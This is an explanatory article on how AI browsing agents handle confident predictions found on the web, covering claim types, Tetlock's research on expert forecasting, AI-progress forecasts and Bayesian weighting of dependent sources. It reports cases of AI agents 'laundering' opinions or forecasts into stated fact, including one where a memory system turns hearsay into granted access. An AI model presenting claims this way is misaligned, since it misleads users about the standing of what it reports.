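# How AI browsing agents should weigh confident predictions they find on the web

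## What kinds of statement does a browsing agent find on a web page?

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer from what it reads. ChatGPT and Claude both work this way when asked about recent events. A deep research tool is a browsing agent that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), describes a tool that draws on hundreds of online sources and takes 5 to 30 minutes.

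Web pages mix very different kinds of statement. A single news article can contain a report of a past meeting, notice of an upcoming vote, a complaint about the executives and a promise that the deal will close by Christmas, all in the same flat tone. An agent has to distinguish these, as a careful human reader does, and preserve the distinctions through several rounds of selecting and shortening before anyone sees the answer. This is hardest with confident predictions, because they read so much like facts.

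### Five sentences about an airline merger

Take an invented article, published on 12 May, about a rumoured merger of two airlines:

> The boards of the two airlines met on 3 May. Shareholders vote on the merger on 30 September. Both boards have behaved arrogantly. "Completion this year is certain," an analyst said. The airlines will be one company by Christmas.

| Sentence | Claim type | Who claims it | How sure it sounds |
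|---|---|---|---|
| The boards met on 3 May | Reported fact | The writer | Flat, no hedge |
| Shareholders vote on 30 September | Scheduled event | The writer | Flat, no hedge |
| The boards have behaved arrogantly | Commentary | The writer | Flat, no hedge |
| Completion this year is certain | Forecast | An analyst, in a quotation | As sure as words allow |
| The airlines will be one company by Christmas | Forecast | The writer | Flat, no hedge |

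A sentence's claim type is the kind of statement it makes. A *reported fact* is a statement that something has happened or is so, which someone could check now. A false statement of this kind is still a reported fact. A *scheduled event* is something that people have planned for a stated date and that has not yet happened. Someone could check now whether it has been scheduled, for example whether a company has called a vote for 30 September, but expecting it to happen on that date also means assuming that nobody will postpone it. *Commentary* is a writer's or speaker's judgement or interpretation. A *forecast*, or prediction, is a statement about what will happen, which nobody can yet check.

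Fact-checking researchers have drawn similar lines, mostly to set forecasts aside. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) presents a labelling scheme, developed with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, that gives predictions their own category. According to *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks* (2019), the news aggregator Logically filtered predictions out of its claim detector because nobody can fully check them until after the event. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, has a "speculative" label for claims where the task is to judge whether a prediction is plausible, but excludes those claims, along with opinions, from the later phases of its labelling. Excluding predictions is reasonable for a fact-checker, who needs a verdict, but a browsing agent can't always do so because its user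 may have asked about the future.

The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on detecting factual claims, defines an opinion as an unverifiable judgement based on verifiable facts. Its example is the sentence that MIT is one of the best universities in the world, which might express a feeling or might be a claim about rankings. Similarly, "behaved arrogantly" may be based on a refusal to meet the pilots' union, which a reporter could confirm.

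*AVeriTeC* allows a claim to have more than one label, and the analyst's sentence needs two because it reports what the analyst said and also contains a forecast about the merger. The analyst may really have said this even if the merger fails.

### What, who and how sure

Readers confuse what a statement claims, who claims it, and how certain it sounds. A statement's *expressed confidence* is how certain it sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be true. A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "is expected to", that lowers expressed confidence.

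Each property can change without the others changing. "The boards reportedly met on 3 May" has a hedge but is still a reported fact. "The airlines may be one company by Christmas" is the same forecast as before, made with less confidence. Adding "an analyst said" to the front changes only the speaker. People can state wild guesses in the most certain words available, so whether confident public forecasters deserve belief depends on their track records, not their tone.

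The writer's own forecast is harder to recognize than the analyst's, which appears in quotation marks and is attributed to a speaker. The writer is named only in the byline at the top of the page. The word "will" and a date mark the sentence as a forecast, but the date only helps a reader who knows both when the article appeared and what day it is now. An agent that opens the same page on 1 October has a similar problem with the scheduled vote, which should be over by then, because the article doesn't include the result.

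### From the page to the answer

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deep research tools, divides the work into four stages: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that can search, fetch a page, or stop and write. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short piece of text from or about the page). A fetch returns the page's content. The text that searching and fetching give the model is the *retrieved content*.

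A prediction can lose its attribution in the search snippet, before the agent opens the page. If the search engine cuts the article down to "Completion this year is certain", the agent can't see that the claim came from an analyst. It would see this on the full page, but agents don't always open it. Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets among agents' typical errors and call it "surface-level skimming".

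Even an agent that fetches the page may see only parts of it. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets its model Claude write code to filter search results before reading them. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), this improved performance on two search benchmarks by an average of 11% while using 24% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads). Those benchmarks measure whether the agent finds the right answers, not whether the filtered text still names the person speaking. A filter that keeps every line containing "merger" could easily drop a preceding line that names the speaker.

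Other systems hand the page to a second model. In QUEST, an open deep research agent released with its full prompts (Xie, Lin and colleagues, *QUEST*, 2026), a lightweight model receives the page and the agent's goal, then returns the relevant evidence and a short summary. The prompt includes an instruction to keep as much of the original text as possible, which helps, but no instruction to report who is speaking or how sure they are. If the goal is to find out when the merger will complete, the two forecasts are the most relevant sentences on the page because they look like answers.

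QUEST shortens its material again when the agent's working context fills up. Another model condenses the whole history into a list of claims under three headings: trusted, untrusted and uncertain. Each entry has a claim, its sources and a reason, but no field for who made the claim, what type of claim it is or how it was hedged. Under the prompt's rule, a fact is trusted if it is "explicitly stated and unambiguous". A prediction such as "By Christmas the airlines will be one company" is explicitly stated, so it could be listed as trusted. The agent's instructions would then allow it to use the prediction in its answer without searching again. This is an inference from the prompts rather than a measured failure, and a good condenser might well write "the article's author expects" into the claim, although the format doesn't require it.

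When several agents share the work, information can get lost at each handover. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, subagents search in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent, which writes the report. A separate agent then goes through the report and the documents to place the citations. If the lead agent has already restated an analyst's forecast as fact, the citation agent can add the correct web address and still leave the error in place.

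*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured how often a correct judgement about sourcing is lost when one step passes a written summary to the next. It tested badly sourced claims, not forecasts, using 100 invented cases in which several web pages all depended on one weak origin. When asked directly, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the sourcing correctly in 97 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, its answer presented the claim as established in 76 cases. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement of the sourcing to the summary as a label cut that to 3.

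The metadata that search tools return with a page does little to show who made a statement or when. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers, a search result consists of an address, a title, the content and a "page age", which is the date the site was last updated. There is no separate field for an author or speaker, and a forecast made in May would carry an August date if the site was updated in August. Citations in the answer also include up to 150 characters of the cited text. In OpenAI's equivalent tool, a citation records the address, the title and the place in the answer where the model used the source.

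### Laundering

Suppose a user asks what is going on with the two airlines. One agent answers:

> The boards met on 3 May, and shareholders vote on 30 September. The merger is certain to complete this year, and the airlines will be one company by Christmas.

Another answers:

The article reports that the boards met on 3 May and that shareholders are due to vote on 30 September. One analyst says the merger is certain to be completed this year, and the article's writer also predicts that the companies will have merged by Christmas.

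The first answer launders both forecasts. *Laundering* means restating someone's opinion or forecast as a fact in the answer's own voice. Almost every word of the first answer comes from the article, and a link to the article after each sentence would be accurate. But those links would only be *citations*, which show where the agent found a claim. The answer has no *attribution*, which identifies whose claim it is.

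The second answer has *attribution faithfulness*, meaning it preserves the speaker, claim type and degree of certainty of each of the source's claims. Adding caution can also make an answer unfaithful, as in "An analyst thinks the merger might complete this year", when the analyst said "certain".

Laundering occurs in practice. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a model's answer that presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as an uncontested statement. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls a closely related failure "factwashing". In Kwon's example, an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", its memory system records as fact that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step gives her access she never had. Kwon points out that standard measures of factual accuracy would not catch such a rewrite, because the claim itself survived and only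 its standing changed, from hearsay to fact.

Other researchers use the word differently. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) uses "citation laundering" for any claim stronger than the passage it cites, whether in certainty, scope, timing, the relation it asserts or the precision of its numbers. Jiao and colleagues use it to mean treating many pages that repeat one weak source as independent confirmation.

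### The question decides what a sentence is good for

A faithful report of the analyst's words is the right answer to some questions and beside the point for others.

If the user asks "what happened?", the sentence about 3 May is the useful one. The analyst's forecast gives no information about the current state of the merger, so an agent that presents it as news hasn't answered the user's question.

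If the user asks "what do analysts expect?", the same forecast is direct evidence of what that one analyst expects, and close to the best possible. The agent should report it with all the certainty the analyst expressed. But it must not present one analyst's view as the view of analysts in general, or count the article's writer as a second analyst.

The hard question is "What will happen?" The analyst's forecast is one piece of evidence about the merger. The agent also needs the *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened in the past (here, how often mergers at this stage go through), and it should mention that shareholders have yet to vote. If the agent only quoted the analyst, it would report the forecast accurately but give the user one person's opinion instead of an estimate.

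Jiao and colleagues built their benchmark on a rule that fits these cases well. An agent may assert a claim if it has direct or verified evidence, but if it has only a first-hand report, it may only attribute the claim. It must hedge claims from relayed or unverified reports and mark its own inferences as inferences. They present this as a convention for their task rather than a general law. Under this rule, an agent could never assert that the merger will complete on the basis of the analyst's quotation.

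### Scoring a forecast

A forecast becomes checkable once enough time has passed, provided it was worded clearly. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, give the example of a pundit who announces that a politician "could get elected" and can claim to have been right whether or not the politician wins. For anyone to score it, a forecast needs a precise condition and an end date. Without an end date it can never be proved wrong, because the event could still happen later. "One company by Christmas" has a date, but its condition is loose, since it might mean that the legal deal has closed or that passengers see one name on the planes.

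*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose the analyst has called 20 mergers certain, a probability of 100%, and 15 of them (75%) went through. The analyst is then overconfident by 25 percentage points. One forecast can't show this. If the airlines do merge, that is very little evidence of how often the analyst's "certain" forecasts come true.

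The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). For the analyst's 20 mergers, the 15 that went through each add (1 − 1)² = 0 and the 5 that failed each add (1 − 0)² = 1, so the score is 5/20 = 0.25. Someone who answered 50% every time would also have scored 0.25. A forecaster who said 75% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which five deals would fail, and would have scored (15 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0.5625)/20, or about 0.19.

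## How accurate are confident public predictions?

Real political experts are overconfident, like the invented analyst who called 20 mergers certain and was right about 15. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Tetlock's work.

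### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005; new edition 2017) covers forecasts that 284 experts made over almost 20 years. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and that they took part anonymously.

Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each one was, according to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment* on Jason Collins's website. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives the total number of forecasts as 28,000, and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives it as more than 82,000. Both are probably right, since 28,000 questions with three ratings each would make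 about 84,000 ratings.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on *discrimination*, which is how well their ratings separated events that happened from those that didn't. The forecaster who gave every merger a 75% chance had perfect calibration but no discrimination.

The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference.

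The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Those Tetlock called *hedgehogs* explained most things with one big idea and were far more likely than others to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible". *Foxes* drew on many sources and ideas, and often said "maybe" or "however". Gardner and Tetlock write that random guessing would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly, while the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes narrowly beat the simple rules too. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that on longer-term questions, the more hedgehogs knew, the worse they did, because they used their knowledge to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

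The forecasters were also slow to learn from surprises. Under probability theory, the odds they had stated beforehand determined how far they should revise their beliefs after an unexpected result. Foxes made about 59% of that revision and hedgehogs 19%.

The largest errors came from people who forecast dramatic change. *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?* (Tetlock, 2006), a newspaper column, describes ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance on average, and 15% of those scenarios came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true. If every boomster had said exactly 65%, their Brier score would have been about 0.38, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

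Experts whom the media sought out did worse than obscure ones. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, Tetlock wrote that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". Thinking style also predicted accuracy, so an article from Marquette Law School can't be quite right that fame, which predicted lower accuracy, was the only consistent predictor. Fame and thinking style probably overlap, because hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, make better television guests. The study can't show whether fame makes experts overconfident or overconfident experts become famous.

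These results may not fully carry over to articles that a browsing agent opens, for two reasons. Tetlock's experts answered set questions in private, and they might have spoken differently in public, probably with more confidence, because the media reward it. The questions may also have been unusually hard. In *Tackling Tetlock*, a 2005 post on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had picked disputed questions, which makes experts look worse than they would across everything they know. Tetlock doesn't think people should ignore experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said British politicians who cited his book as a reason to do so during the Brexit debate were making a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

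### Columnists and Sunday talk shows

A smaller study looked at predictions that people had chosen to make in public. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), five students at Hamilton College in New York State (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues) scored the predictions of 26 columnists, politicians and other guests on American political talk shows. They chose the 26 at random from a list of widely read columnists and regular guests, then searched samples of their columns and appearances from September 2007 to December 2008. They found 472 predictions, according to a 2012 summary of the study.

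Forecasters gained a point for each prediction that leaned the right way, lost one for each that leaned the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided each forecaster's total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could range from −10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman made 17 predictions. He got 15 right and one wrong and hedged on the other, which gave him a score of 8.2. The columnist George Will made 48 predictions, the most of anyone, and scored 0.8.

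Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. The students couldn't tell whether the other 16 differed from chance, often because they had ten or fewer predictions to test. The college announced this as *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, and the students concluded much the same. But failing to find a difference in ten predictions is weak evidence that there is none. An agent that read only the headline would see a stronger claim than the statistics support.

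A coin flip is also an odd benchmark because many of the predictions were easy, as the students noted. Maureen Dowd of *The New York Times* predicted that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time, which took no special insight in 2008. Liberals also scored better than conservatives in a period that ended with a large Democratic victory. The gap remained when the students removed predictions about the November election, but they were rightly wary of generalising from 16 months, since a forecaster may do well in one period because their side happened to be winning.

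Predictions in flat language ("will" or "won't") came true more often than predictions that something would "probably" or "probably not" happen, which suggests that confidence is worth something. Pundits may save flat language for safe predictions. The students suggest instead that guests prepare their opinions before a show, or want to sound sure. But flat language was also the normal way to make a prediction, and words like "unlikely" were rare, so a reader can infer little from "will" in a column about how sure the writer is. The study also doesn't show how often "will" ought to be right, because its scoring gave "probably" the same credit as "certainly".

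### Forecasters with a record

Both studies leave open whether anyone is reliably good at prediction. Forecasting tournaments were a way to find out. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored one in which five teams competed to predict political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, planned to use 2,400 volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers scored those probabilities once the answers were known.

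A few volunteers did far better than the rest, and the project named them *superforecasters*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock and Gardner's book on the project, superforecasters were 30% more accurate than professional CIA analysts who could read classified information. Their consistency matters more, because someone always comes top by luck. The correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second.

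Past accuracy helps predict future accuracy, provided someone has measured it over many questions. One striking hit or miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. As Tetlock pointed out in a 2016 interview with On the Media, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who calls things 95% likely should be wrong 5% of the time.

A browsing agent may now forecast better than most of the people whose predictions it reads. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on standard tournament questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

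### Published predictions are a selected sample

Tournament forecasts are a poor guide to what a search engine returns, because a tournament keeps every forecast and the web doesn't.

Editors filter predictions before an agent can find them. Tetlock asked Knowledge at Wharton's listeners to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One is confident that fundamentalists will stage a coup within a couple of years. The other lists sources of both instability and stability, and thinks it most likely that nothing much will change. The producer chooses the expert who predicts a coup. Forecasts that nothing much will change did well in Tetlock's study, but an agent searching for predictions about Saudi Arabia may never find one.

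Wording hides some misses, and the Hamilton students found subtler examples than the pundit's "could get elected". They couldn't score Dowd's prediction that Barack Obama would never be at his best around Hillary Clinton. Senator Chuck Schumer, who supported Clinton for the nomination, sometimes predicted only that there would be a clear winner by a certain date. This was safer than predicting that Clinton would win, and it helped him get 11 of 13 predictions right.

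People then forget what was predicted. Each December *The Economist* publishes a special issue on the coming year. Halfway through 2011, Gardner and Tetlock looked back at the issue about that year and found no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of nobody else who had correctly predicted any of them. Few readers go back to check like this, and forecasters can misremember their own predictions. Many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

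Correct predictions get plenty of attention. Suppose 200 pundits each predict a different upheaval without hedging, and each upheaval has a 5% chance of happening. About ten of the pundits will be right by luck. Those ten can go on television as people who saw the upheavals coming, and articles about them will rank well in searches for who predicted each event. Tetlock compared hedgehogs to batters who swing for a home run every time. They strike out a lot, but nearly always one of them has just hit a home run.

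An article praising someone's past prediction is a poor substitute for a track record. An agent would also need to know how many other predictions the person made.

### Why confidence persuades people, and when it should

Audiences are part of the problem. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone described a *confidence heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. They showed participants forecasts of whether particular stocks would rise, made by two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. The cases were artificial, but the results fit what Tetlock says about television. Separate experiments have tested whether assertive wording sways language models in the same way.

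Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy makes some sense, because in everyday life people who know the answer usually sound surer than people who are guessing. It also works well where forecasters quickly find out whether they were right. According to Gardner and Tetlock, weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated professional groups researchers have studied. Both groups make explicit predictions and get clear feedback soon afterwards, so weather forecasters, for example, learn when to forecast a 70% chance of rain. Someone who predicts the state of the Middle East in ten years gets feedback only once, a decade later, and by then can usually argue about what the prediction meant.

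Being well calibrated doesn't let a forecaster predict further ahead. Gardner and Tetlock wrote in 2011 that weather forecasts beyond a week were no better than a coin flip. They also recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, while working as a statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-long forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

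An agent should therefore give the same word different weight depending on who uses it. When a weather service says something is "almost certain" to happen tomorrow, its forecasters have tested that phrase thousands of times. When the airline analyst says "certain", it might mean 75%, or the analyst might say it about every deal.

### When the bold forecasts were right

All of this could tempt an agent to distrust anyone who sounds sure. Hedgehogs have had some spectacular successes, though. Winston Churchill warned about Nazi Germany from 1933, when more moderate politicians thought Britain could live with it. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be over-represented on any list of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though their average was worse. (Churchill was just as sure that self-government for India would be a disaster.)

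Recent AI progress is a harder case, because the cautious forecasters were wrong as a group. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

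| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
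| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The 2054 figure comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". An agent that read both men that summer and sided with Marcus, the less excited of the two, would have been wrong.

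Another bold forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, held up fairly well. It described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

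Other trackers have found lower accuracy. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker with no named author, had graded five high-profile predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it counted as wrong included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

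The two verdicts are compatible because they measure different things. The Ledger records whether the event happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how far off the forecast was and in which direction. Todd estimates that readers would have done pretty well to expect what company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Most such promises would miss a strict deadline but still be closer to the truth than a forecast of 2054.

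Giving credit for near misses carries some risk. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* quotes a review of Tetlock's book in which the critic Louis Menand lists "just off on timing" as one of the standard excuses. This defence is fair only once the event has happened, so a forecaster whose event is always 18 months away can't use it.

Todd's evidence is also narrower than it looks from the list of misses. The benchmark scores, the revenue and the solved mathematics problems all depended on how fast AI improved, so anyone who misjudged that trend would get most of them wrong. The misses are therefore closer to one big surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Cautious forecasts did well when the outcome depended on something else. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

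A blanket discount on confident forecasts is still reasonable if it means treating a pundit's "certain" as less than 100%. Even the AI company leaders, whose forecasts are the best case for boldness, gave timelines that had to be stretched by up to a factor of three. But a rule that moves every bold forecast towards "nothing much will change" would have made the errors about AI worse.

Tetlock's results support that second rule less than they first seem to. The simple method that beat his experts was to predict more of the same, which means predicting more growth when something is growing quickly. Todd blames many of his own misses on departing from this method. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so extrapolating it would have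 been more accurate, though nobody could be sure at the time which trend to extend.

An agent that finds a confident forecast should therefore look for the speaker's record and the current trend before deciding how much to discount it. If a chief executive's earlier promises took twice as long as stated, the agent can double the time given in the new one. If it finds nothing about the airline analyst except the word "certain", it should rely mostly on the base rate.

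## How far should one confident prediction move an estimate?

An agent that relies mostly on the base rate can still give the analyst's prediction some weight. It can calculate how much with *Bayes' theorem*, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The calculation

Suppose that 15% of mergers at this stage go through by the end of the year, and that the analyst confidently predicts completion for 60% of the mergers that go through and 40% of those that don't. All three numbers are invented.

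Out of 1,000 such mergers, 150 go through, and the analyst confidently predicts completion for 90 of them. The analyst also confidently predicts completion for 340 of the 850 that don't go through. Of these 430 predictions, 90 come true, or about 21%. An agent that started at 15% should therefore move to about 21% when it reads "Completion this year is certain".

Working in odds gives the same answer and is easier when there are several pieces of evidence. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

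1. Convert the base rate to odds: 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176.
2. Find the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
3. Multiply the two: 0.176 × 1.5 ≈ 0.265.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.265 / 1.265 ≈ 21%.

The analyst's tone matters only if the analyst says "certain" more often about mergers that succeed than about those that fail. An estimate of 95% would require a likelihood ratio of about 108. If the analyst called 60% of the successful mergers certain, they could call only about one in 180 of the failed mergers certain.

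Silence is evidence too. If the analyst had studied this merger and declined to predict completion, the estimate should fall to about 11%.

A hit rate alone isn't enough to work out the ratio. The analyst from earlier called 20 mergers certain and was right about 15. If 75% of all the mergers that analyst covered went through, the word "certain" carried no information and the ratio was 1. If only 15% went through, the ratio was 17. An agent also needs the outcomes of the deals the analyst didn't call certain, and articles rarely mention those.

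### When the agent knows nothing about the speaker

Philosophers have long disagreed about when people may believe a speaker they know little about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. *Reductionists* think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, while *non-reductionists* think a hearer may believe the speaker unless there is a reason not to. Reductionists object that the looser rule would allow someone to believe a random blogger. Non-reductionists answer that the stricter rule would stop a traveller from believing a stranger's directions to a hotel.

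The reductionists have the stronger case about forecasts. Trusting strangers makes sense mainly because people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper about which experts a novice should trust, imagines someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Every forecaster is at least partly in that speaker's position, because nobody has seen whether the airlines will merge, whereas the stranger knows where the hotel is.

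An agent that knows nothing about an analyst should therefore use a ratio close to 1. This is milder than distrust, which would mean using a ratio below 1 and treating the prediction as a sign that the merger will fail.

A track record can justify a much higher ratio, and a non-expert can check it. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. Astronomers' eclipse forecasts have been right so often that an agent can state them almost as facts.

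Some philosophers go further and argue for *preemption*, the view that an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons instead of adding to them. Preemption works for eclipse predictions, but for the merger it would mean ignoring the base rate in favor of someone whose predictions have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

### Five analysts or five articles

If five analysts of the same quality independently predict completion, the agent multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total, and the estimate rises to about 57%. If five articles all quote the same analyst, the estimate stays at 21%.

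Goldman shows why. Once the agent has counted analyst X, a second analyst Y contributes this ratio:

P(Y predicts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y predicts it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y repeats everything X says, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The ratio is also 1 if Y repeats only 80% of what X says, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.

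Whether two analysts would make the same mistakes matters more than whether they agree. Good analysts often agree because they are both right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are copying.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that opinions can add evidence even when they aren't independent. It is hard to dispute that a pure copyist adds nothing, so the disagreement matters most for people who give a claim some thought before repeating it. For these cases, Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that the second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. His agreement adds some evidence because he might have disagreed with her.

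Suppose a newspaper plays Chad's part, and its editors drop one in ten of the forecasts that will turn out wrong and none that will turn out right. Seeing the analyst's forecast there multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.9, which raises the estimate from 21% to about 23%. Most editors probably can't spot even one bad forecast in ten, so a reprint should usually raise the estimate by less than that.

People can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who work out the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. If they all say the chicken is male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, because they all get the same chickens wrong. Merger analysts who have never read each other's work may still share an assumption about what regulators will do.

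Most real sources fall somewhere between copies and strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each estimate a quantity. They found that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and often a surprisingly small number. If the errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large on average and all have the same correlation ρ with each other, then k sources are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones:

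| Correlation between errors | What 5 sources are worth | What 100 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the 95 extra sources add about as much as one more independent source. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no forecasts, but it gives an estimate of about 31% for five analysts with that correlation, closer to the 21% for copies than to the 57% for independent analysts.

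*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for a yes-or-no case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 1 if they are copies. The popular advice to count each source once therefore throws away evidence unless the reports are copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were told to count each source once and did so in all 744 test cases, which moved their answers further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were unrelated, but it did better when the reports were copies.

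The same caution applies to research tools that split work between several agents. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may supply much less independent information than a reader would expect from three messages.

### One analyst out of how many?

The 21% figure assumes that the agent picked an analyst first and then looked up what that analyst said. But a search starts from the prediction and finds whoever made it.

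Suppose five independent analysts cover the merger and only confident predictions of completion get published. An agent that finds one knows only that at least one of the five made that prediction. At least one analyst does so for 99% of the mergers that go through (1 − 0.4⁵) and 92% of those that don't (1 − 0.6⁵). The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, which moves the estimate from 15% to 16%. With 20 analysts, the estimate would hardly move.

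If the agent could see that the other four analysts had declined to predict completion, the estimate would fall to about 5%. The agent won't learn this by searching for "merger certain", but it might by searching for everything analysts have said about the deal.

### What the forecaster wants and knows

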